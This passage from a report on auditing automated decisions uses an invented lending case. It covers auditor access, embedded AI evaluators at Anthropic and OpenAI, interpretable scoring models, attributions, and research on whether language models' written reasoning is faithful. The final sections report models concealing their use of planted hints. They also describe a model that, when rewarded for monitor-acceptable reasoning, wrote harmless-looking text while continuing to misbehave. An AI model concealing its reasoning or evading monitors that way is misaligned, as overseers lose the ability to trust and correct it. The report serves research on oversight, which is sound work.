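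| Outside auditor | Any case in full, plus the record of who read or deleted what | Reads on the lender's premises and takes no copies |

Access is easiest to grant to applicants, since the data are their own, and they may also find the most errors per page read. A developer at the provider would need only ten misread payslips, with the names and account numbers replaced, to reproduce the fault, so the lender need not send the provider its whole log.

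Who picks the cases matters most for auditors. A lender choosing 50 traces to show can choose 50 with monthly payslips. If the auditor instead picks 50 of the 2,000 at random, they can expect to find three misread payslips, with about a 4% chance of finding none. The lender can then deliver each trace with its Merkle proof, which the auditor checks against a root that a witness has held since before the audit began. This stops the lender from quietly correcting a trace after learning that the auditor wants it.

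### METR at Anthropic

AI companies have the same problem with auditors on a larger scale, because the evidence about their models includes training methods that competitors would want to see. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outside evaluators study it and share their evidence and conclusions.

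Six METR employees have equipment and workspace provided by Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic being able to veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories. EconoTimes does not mention any power for Anthropic to delay publication.

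Reviewers with this kind of access can find errors that a public reader would probably miss. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report using some non-public material and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but it relied partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release and judged the evidence in the report inadequate.

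The public sees much less than the evaluators do. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post, a broader term than those EconoTimes reported. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

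METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Such statements are informative because they vary. The November statement warned readers that they could not see much of the case, while METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

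A committee of the British parliament tried to see the redacted parts of the report. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the report and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. For now, the committee has to rely on METR's judgement and on Anthropic's statement that it broadly agrees with the conclusions.

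### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as "embedded assessors". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the plan, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out that group's terms in detail.

| Assessor | Subject | Material |
| --- | --- | --- |
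| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions, records of training and evaluation, monitoring records |
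| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, many transcripts of earlier runs |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | The models' internals |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes considerable limits on what the assessors may publish from this material, much of which consists of logs and traces. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. Transluce must send OpenAI its report before releasing it, and may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. Redactions to Apollo Research's findings can cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish information it learns from an OpenAI employee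 only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes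 the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but considers it well short of Altman's promise.

The scope problem Von Arx raised is probably more serious than the redactions. An assessor that has read a document knows what OpenAI removed and can warn readers about it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the pilot. But an assessor cannot warn readers about a fault in records that it never saw. Transluce's terms offer the best protection against this, because it will publish a list of the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

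Transluce's unredacted findings will also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear disputes about access and redactions. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and its members will be able to compare the public version with the original. The British committee has no original to consult, and fingerprints could help a little in such cases. An evaluator could treat each paragraph of its full report as an entry in a Merkle tree, add a random value to each so that nobody could guess the text, and publish the root. If the company released a previously redacted paragraph years later, anyone could confirm that the evaluator had written it.

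## Showing how a scoring model reached its result

To show how a scoring model turns its inputs into a number or a class, developers can use a model simple enough to read directly, or train whatever model predicts best and compute explanations of its results afterwards. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) distinguishes global explanations, which cover the whole model, from local explanations, which cover one decision. At the invented lender, an officer reviewing a refusal needs a local explanation, while a developer who suspects that the model gives too little weight to long service needs a global one.

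### Models that people can read

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a reader works through from the top until one applies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether somebody will be arrested within two years of release from jail or prison:

```
if age 18-20 and male                        -> arrest
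else if age 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences     -> arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences           -> arrest
else                                         -> no arrest
```

An algorithm learned these rules from data. In Broward County, Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. The algorithm searches for the list with the lowest value of

```
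share of training cases the list gets wrong  +  λ × number of rules
```

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older methods add conditions one at a time, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Small decision trees are readable for the same reason as short rule lists, since each path from the top of the tree to an outcome is one rule.

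An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

```
score = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)
```

A display can draw one chart per input. To reproduce a score, a reader finds the applicant's value on each chart, reads off the height of the curve and adds the heights to the starting value β0. The invented lender's score works this way, and its two charts show straight lines, though learned curves can bend. Some models that look opaque are also additive. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert a large collection of shallow trees into this form, with extra terms for pairs of inputs.

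Those extra terms matter when the effect of one input depends on another. Another 100 euros of monthly repayments lowers an applicant's score by 6.7 points at an income of 1,500 euros, but by 3.1 points at 3,250 euros. Separate curves for income and repayments can't reproduce this difference, so the lender would need to chart the two together or, as it does now, give the model their ratio. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy on data where complex interactions dominate, but otherwise compete well with neural networks on tables of data, particularly small ones.

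A curve can be easy to read and still describe the world incorrectly. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can produce quite different curves from the same data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes a model whose chart for race is flat because the racial bias has shifted into postcode. The bias is visible on the postcode chart, but only a reader who knows the area would recognise it.

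There is no single best readable model either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models built from small trees and methods that search for a formula did best at predicting quantities. No stable ranking emerged for sorting cases into two classes, as in approving or refusing a loan, so a lender would have to try several methods on its own data.

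### Attributions and the Shapley value

An attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to a result, relative to a stated reference. Attributions usually appear in a bar chart. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan request, where the bars rank the applicant's job, salary and age. The paper also surveys systems that let users correct a model through such displays.

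In the invented case, suppose the reference is an applicant with a debt ratio of 25% and five years in the job.

| Invented case | Reference | Applicant, as recorded | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt ratio | 25% | 43.3% | −18.3 |
| Years in the job | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| Score | 45 | 24.7 | −20.3 |

This is simple because the score is additive. When inputs interact, the effect attributed to each depends on which one changes first. Suppose the lender wants to divide the −18.3 between income and repayments, and the reference applicant earns 3,000 euros and repays 750. Changing the income to 1,500 first raises the ratio from 25% to 50%, which lowers the score by 25 points. If the repayments change to 650 first, the ratio falls to 21.7%. Changing the income then raises it to 43.3%, which lowers the score by only 21.7 points.

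The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, settles this by averaging over every possible order. Income gets the average of −25 and −21.7, which is −23.3. Repayments get the average of +3.3 and +6.7, which is +5. Together they make −18.3 again. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the general formula for the contribution φ of input i:

```
φ(i) = sum over all groups S that leave out i of

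       |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!  ×  [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
```

Here d is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group S, and v(S) is the expected score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have reference values. The square bracket is the change in score from adding input i to the group. The fraction before it is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Contributions calculated this way add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, and an input that never affects the score gets zero.

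The calculation grows quickly, because d inputs form 2 to the power of d groups. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

The choice of reference affects the result much more than most bar charts show. Suppose the invented lender used a typical refused applicant instead, with a ratio of 40%, one year in the job and a score of 22. The ratio would then contribute −3.3 and job tenure +6. The applicant's four years in the job count against them in one chart and in their favour in the other, although the model and the score are the same. A display should therefore state its reference next to the bars. Software may also draw the reference values from real data in several ways. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight definitions and found that one common choice, drawing values from cases similar to the applicant's, reflected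 correlations in the data more than the model's behaviour.

### Local approximations and counterfactuals

Another approach is to fit a simple model that approximates the scoring model near a single case. A program makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the scoring model on each, and fits a straight line to the scores. LIME, a widely used method, works roughly like this.

For the invented applicant, a line fitted near an income of 1,500 euros would rise by about 2.9 points for each extra 100 euros. It would predict approval at an income of 1,685 euros, close to the true figure of 1,711. But at the applicant's real income of 3,250 euros, the line would predict a score of 75, while the model gives 48. The approximation is useful only near the case it was fitted to, and a bar chart of its slopes does not show where it stops being useful.

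A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. To reach a score of 30 with four years in the job, the invented applicant needs a ratio of 38%, which means an income of about 1,711 euros (650 / 0.38). The lender could therefore write: "We would have approved your application if your recorded income had been about 1,711 euros." Applicants can understand this without knowing anything about the model.

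However, a refusal has many counterfactuals. The invented applicant would also have passed with repayments 80 euros lower, with seven full years in the job, or with one more year and repayments 50 euros lower. The smallest of these changes depends on how many euros the lender treats as equal to a year. Rudin objects that the smallest change can differ from person to person and may depend on circumstances the database does not contain. A change can also affect other inputs. If the applicant could get a rise only by changing employers, job tenure would drop to zero and approval would require an income of 2,167 euros instead of 1,711.

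### Finding the misread payslip

In the invented case, the attributions and the counterfactual accurately reflect the model but don't reveal the misread payslip, because the error happened before the data reached the model. The same is true of a letter that gives only the debt ratio as the reason. An applicant who earns 3,250 euros might wonder why the lender asks for 1,711 in its letter, but only because the applicant already knows the figure that the lender got wrong.

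A loan officer needs a display that puts each input beside the document it came from:

| Input to the score | Value used | Text in the source | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | 1,500 euros | Payslip: "Pay period: fortnight. Pay: 1,500.00 EUR" | −23.3 |
| Monthly repayments | 650 euros | Loan statement: "Monthly instalment: 650.00 EUR" | +5 |
| Years in the job | 4 | Employer's letter: "employed for four years" | −2 |

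The fault is entirely in the first row. Here the attribution only helps a busy officer decide which document to check first. Income moved the score most, so a mistake in the income is the most likely to have changed the decision.

### The dispute over high-stakes decisions

Rudin argues that decisions with serious consequences for people should use models that people can read. Her main reason is that an explanation added afterwards cannot match a complex model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are.

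An explanation may predict a model's results well and still misdescribe how the model calculates them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two could produce the same pattern. A readable model would have shown what the tool calculates, though not whether the pattern is fair.

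Rudin's argument about typing errors comes closest to the invented lending case. If people mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three entries. Rudin writes that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS forms and that they sometimes determine bail decisions. A short model has fewer entries to get wrong, and each entry is easier to check.

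Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate, calling it a myth for tables of meaningful data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. However, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* reports that combining many decision trees greatly improves on a single tree but makes the model harder to read. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability, but their own benchmark cannot settle the question because it includes no opaque models.

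Companies also have reasons to prefer opaque models. They can charge for each prediction of a secret model, but could not charge much for three rules printed in a journal. Readable models also take more expertise and computing time to build. Some people believe that secrecy stops applicants from gaming a score, but Rudin answers that a well-designed credit score should reward the behaviour that makes someone creditworthy. Complex models may also find patterns that analysts would miss, although a readable model can often use the same pattern once somebody has found it.

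Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer has to prove that no such readable model exists. According to the paper, opaque models would then rarely, if ever, be deployed for these decisions. Because it is hard to prove that no such model exists, Rudin's weaker proposal seems the better rule to start with. It would require organisations introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This would take little effort and would replace a general argument about accuracy with a number for each case.

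Rudin's position looks like the right starting point for a lender with a handful of named inputs. But the invented lender already has a fully readable score and still sent the refusal. Researchers have to test whether readable models help people notice errors.

### Experiments with people

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. In the first three experiments, some participants had a model that used two features and others had one that used eight, but the two models gave the same prediction as each other for almost every apartment.

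People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They were no more likely to follow its predictions on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate. To test whether people could catch a large error, the experiment included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

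The third and fourth experiments suggest why. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message warning them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They corrected the prices more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the figures on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself.

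The participants were laypeople working with one linear model, so the effect may differ in size for loan officers. The formula did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing how much weight the model put on bathrooms. That would have been much harder with an opaque model. Seeing the formula is useful to somebody who has time to look for a model's weak spots, but it may hinder somebody pricing one apartment after another. The invented lender could therefore give developers the full formula and show officers the source documents first, with the formula a click away.

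More recent experiments are closer to real work. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, including credit applications and real financial transactions. Reviewers saw the model's score either alone or with a Shapley bar chart and short written reasons. Each explanation used one of eight definitions of the reference.

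| Compared with no explanation | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference from similar cases | × 0.99 | × 1.58 |
| Reference from counterfactual cases | × 1.02 | × 1.55 |
| Reference fixed at the average | × 1.05 | × 1.49 |
| Each reference value drawn separately from the data | × 1.19 | × 1.20 |

None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, but the margins of error are wide. Even the × 1.19 in the last row is compatible with anything from about × 0.8 to × 1.7, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The rise in confidence is clearer, and it is worrying because reviewers became surer of decisions that were no better. This encourages over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Technical measures of explanation quality did not help to pick a good display. Charts that concentrated on a few inputs, which designers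 often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can find a model's weak regions in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* They trained an additive model to predict bicycle rentals on too little data, so that some of its curves became implausible, including one that showed demand rising in high winds. After practising on 16 cases with feedback, 42 participants made predictions with an average error of 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. But they correctly picked out the range of values where the model was most wrong only about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A chat assistant that answered questions about the curves helped no more than a page of written answers.

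This result is more hopeful than the others, but it is hard to say how much the curves contributed, because no group worked without them. Kruschel and colleagues had also told participants that the model was imperfect, and half the practice cases were ones it got badly wrong. Anyone with experience of cycling in strong wind could have corrected the wind prediction without the curves.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews the wider literature and calls the evidence mixed. Several studies it cites found that explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not the system was right.

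### Planted defects

The faults in a real model are rarely known in advance, so researchers plant a defect and test whether an explanation exposes it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained an image model on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The model learned the backgrounds. When shown only sky or bamboo, it chose the matching class 97% of the time. Heat maps, which are attributions drawn over an image, highlighted the background. But when the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, the heat maps for those images looked much the same as they did with correct labels.

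They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed models and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend each one for sale. A sound model got median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the type of heat map. The model that relied on backgrounds got medians of 2 or 3, so the testers had doubts but did not clearly reject it. They did reject the model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1 or 2, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

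In that study the explanations were at least broadly correct. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a harder case, in which nobody knows what to look for. The planted shortcuts included a hospital tag on X-rays, a striped pattern and a blurred background. The heat maps could highlight a visible tag, but they also highlighted it for models that did not use it, which would lead a developer to look for a fault that did not exist. None of the methods reliably detected the blur.

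Two hundred people then rated dog-breed models. Without explanations, the median rating for a model relying on a shortcut was 4. With any of three types of explanation it was 3, which still did not amount to rejecting the model. Telling people about possible shortcuts helped only the group whose display measured the influence of named concepts, where the median fell to 2.

These results count against a claim in Rudin's paper. She describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine, on X-ray images. She writes that the problem "would never have gone unnoticed" with a readable or even an explained model, but the people in the 2022 study had explanations and mostly did not reject the faulty models.

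Work from 2025 has made planted defects easier to locate, at least for researchers who know they are there. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an emotion classifier trained on recordings with added coughs. The explanation method gave the cough more weight than other parts of the recording about 92% of the time. It also gave the cough a little weight when applied to a model trained on clean recordings, so a developer would need to compare models before drawing conclusions.

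*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) explains one reason why heat maps miss shortcuts. The researchers added a coloured or patterned patch to training images. The misclassified image they then examined had no patch, so a heat map of it could not show one. The remedy is to trace the mistake to the training images that influenced it most, and to the regions within them that mattered.

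Models also learn shortcuts from tables of data. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) reports a test with an invented column that matched the answers in the training data but was random noise in the validation data. The column's influence rose quickly during training, and its effect was unstable. Developers can look for these warning signs, although the model's poor results on the validation data would have alerted them anyway. Such faults are easier to spot in named columns than in patches of pixels. For example, most readers would question the rule "branch 7: approve" if it appeared in the invented lender's rule list.

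In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative explanations left people worse at predicting a model's answers than no explanation at all. Participants studied examples of a model's answers, some with explanations, and then tried to predict its answers to new images. One experiment, with 242 people, used a model biased in telling huskies from wolves.

### Which faults each display can reveal

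Adebayo and colleagues (2020) sort faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model itself, or the input at the time of use. The misread payslip is an input fault. The researchers found that when a model was given an image unlike its training data, its heat map could look much the same as one from a model trained for that kind of image. A normal-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that the input was sound.

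A warning about unusual inputs, like the red message in the apartment experiment, would be easy to add, but it might not help the invented applicant, because an income of 1,500 euros a month is ordinary. The lender would do better to have the software compare the pay period on the payslip with the period the income field is meant to cover.

| Display | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
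| Rule list, small tree or points score | A wrong or missing rule; an input the model should not use | Misread inputs; bias carried by a stand-in such as postcode |
| One curve per input | An implausible effect, such as demand rising with wind | Misread inputs; effects that depend on two inputs together, unless they have their own chart |
| Attribution | Heavy reliance on an irrelevant input that is present in this case | Misread inputs; shortcuts absent from this case; wrong labels in the training data |
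| Local approximation | An effect in the wrong direction near this case | Misread inputs; anything the model does further away |
| Counterfactual | A result that turns on an irrelevant detail | Misread inputs; faults involving inputs that the explanation leaves unchanged |
| Influential training examples | Shortcuts and wrong labels in the training data | Misread inputs; errors in the scoring software |
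| Warning about unusual inputs | Rare values and odd combinations | Misread inputs that look ordinary |
| Input value beside its source | Misread, mistyped or outdated inputs | False source documents; every fault in the model |

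## Showing how a language model reached its answer

In the invented lending case, anyone can recalculate the score by hand, but no formula shows how the language model got a monthly income of 1,500 euros from the text of the payslip. A display can offer three kinds of evidence about such a step: the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, an explanation requested afterwards, and measurements of activity inside the model.

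A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer can therefore influence the answer, though it may not. If someone asks for an explanation afterwards, the model generates new text based on a conversation that already contains the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced that answer. Software can also record the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. These measurements don't depend on the model's own words, but they require direct access to the model, which only the provider has for most commercial models.

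### Testing written reasoning with hints

Nobody has a true account of a model's reasoning to compare the written one with, so researchers plant an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The faithfulness rate is

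```
cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint
-----------------------------------------------
    cases where the hint changed the answer
```

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length and detail don't show that the reasoning is complete. The group also trained models in settings that rewarded using a hint. These models used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

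Young ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size predicted its rate very little, and the type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer key obtained through unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation.

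These percentages depend on the test as much as on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study, 59% in Chua and Evans's earlier *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), and 74.8% in Young's study. Young suggests that his figure is higher because his hints were more explicit, his criterion was broader, and the hosted model may have changed. The scoring method also makes a large difference. Young's main method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning had depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted certain key phrases and sent only the remaining cases to other models, gave 82.6% on the same texts. For the professor hint, the main method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. Reasoning that mentions the professor but claims to reach the answer independently could fail the main method and pass the second. A display should therefore not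 print "75% faithful" beside a model's name.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model performs many computations at once, and any readable text has to leave some out. In some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful texts were faithful according to other tests. Larger budgets for generating reasoning also raised the share of mentions, to as much as 90% in some settings. The distinction is fair, but it does little to help somebody looking for a fault if the missing part decided the answer.

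*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. One sign is that a model answers yes to both "Is A taller than B?" and "Is B taller than A?", giving a different argument each time.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, sort the known failures by how people can detect them and what the text is still good for:

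| Failure | Example | How to detect it | What the text is still good for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justifying an answer that came from elsewhere | A hint decides the answer, and the reasoning gives other grounds | Change the input and compare the answers | Little, because it misleads about the cause |
| Silent correction | One step gives a triangle's longest side as 16, and a later step uses the correct 13 | Read the steps closely | The answer can be right although the written route is wrong |
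| Hidden shortcut | The reasoning is coherent, but the model also used a memorised pattern | Measure activity inside the model | A partial account, once somebody has validated it |

A person who only reads the text can see silent correction but none of the others. Even so, Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that written reasoning is faithful. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

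### When a task needs the reasoning

A hint like "the answer is B" takes no work to use, so a model can follow it without writing out any reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) included clues that take some working out. It used mathematics questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. If the model got the question right with the clue, it must have used it. Some of the 131 clues contained the answer, while others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002.

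When the model could not work out the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which the text plausibly left out both the steps and the use of a clue. This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which reasoning passed if it contained every major step, even if it never mentioned a clue. In METR's example, reasoning that attributes the steps of a calculation to a dream would pass. When METR required the model to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The relaxed definition is still useful for finding faults, because a developer who can see the calculation can check it, whatever source the model gives for it. METR also had to prompt the models to use the clues, which may have made them more likely to disclose that they had.

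Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models. One complex hint gives the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C. Models silently followed simple hints 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same option without a hint. For complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points. Dhoot and Hao caution that some models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them.

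They also measured how much a model needs its written reasoning for a task, as its accuracy with reasoning minus its accuracy when it has to answer immediately. Most models needed to write out a multiplication of large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. The same trace can therefore be informative for one model and much less informative for its successor. In these tests, models usually wrote out their steps even when they could have skipped them, but nothing forces them to. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave.

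In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct answers by the model Gemma-2-9B, planted an error in one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. If the reasoning determines the answer, the error should carry through to the final answer.

| Task | Accuracy without interference | Planted errors that led to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
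| School mathematics problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the errors in the school problems were altered numbers or operations, while the others were misleading sentences. Jia and Mu therefore tried the other combinations too. Misleading sentences in school problems carried through 6.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% for altered numbers in hard arithmetic. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of error. But misleading sentences in hard arithmetic carried through less than a quarter of the time, so the type of error seems to matter more than they suggest. Either way, someone who finds a mistake in the reasoning about an easy task may not have found the cause of a wrong answer.

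Reading an amount from a payslip is easy, so the invented agent's reasoning about it is probably a poor guide to why it misread the payslip. The lender could instead have the model return the pay and the pay period as separate fields, and use ordinary code to calculate the monthly income from them. The income would then depend on what the model wrote. Young describes a similar research method, in which a model translates a question into a program and the program produces the answer. If the model wrongly wrote "month" in the period field, a reader would know how the income came out wrong, but not why the model misread the word on the payslip.

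### Summaries and withheld reasoning

Many users never receive the written reasoning. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the company never returns the raw reasoning. Developers get either a summary or an empty field, depending on a setting, and many models default to the empty field. Anthropic's guide to extended thinking gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for the summaries. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, customers who want the full reasoning of Claude 4 models through Amazon's service have to contact their account team, whereas the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned it to everyone.

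OpenAI has a similar policy. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer the raw text, but companies that run its downloadable gpt-oss models themselves can display it. Developers can request summaries from the hosted models, but these can disappear without warning. On OpenAI's forum, JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one type of summary had started coming back empty.

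When a summary leaves something out, somebody looking for a fault can't tell why. Suppose the summary of the invented payslip reading doesn't mention the pay period. The model may have overlooked the word "fortnight", taken it into account without writing about it, or written about it in a sentence missing from the summary. The first would call for a change to the instructions, while in the last case the provider would have the evidence.

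If the provider returns no reasoning, the reader has only the answer, which usually contains much less. Young searched both texts for key phrases and found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For the downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B, the search found the hint in 93% of the reasoning and none of the answers.

Faithfulness tests have the same difficulty. An outside researcher who runs the hint test on a model with summarised reasoning can't separate the faithfulness of the reasoning from that of the summary. A lender that needs the full text for disputed decisions should either get a contractual right to it from the provider or use a downloadable model for the most important steps. The log should also record which setting applied. Otherwise an empty reasoning field could mean that the provider withheld the reasoning, that the summary failed or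 that the model wrote none.

### Explanations requested afterwards

A loan officer can ask the agent why it recorded 1,500 euros. The software sends the question to the model together with the earlier conversation, and the model writes a reply. The reply may help by pointing to a line in the payslip that the officer missed and can now check. But the model is producing a plausible answer, much as it would if asked about somebody else's output. It doesn't retrieve a stored record of what happened inside it when it produced the figure.

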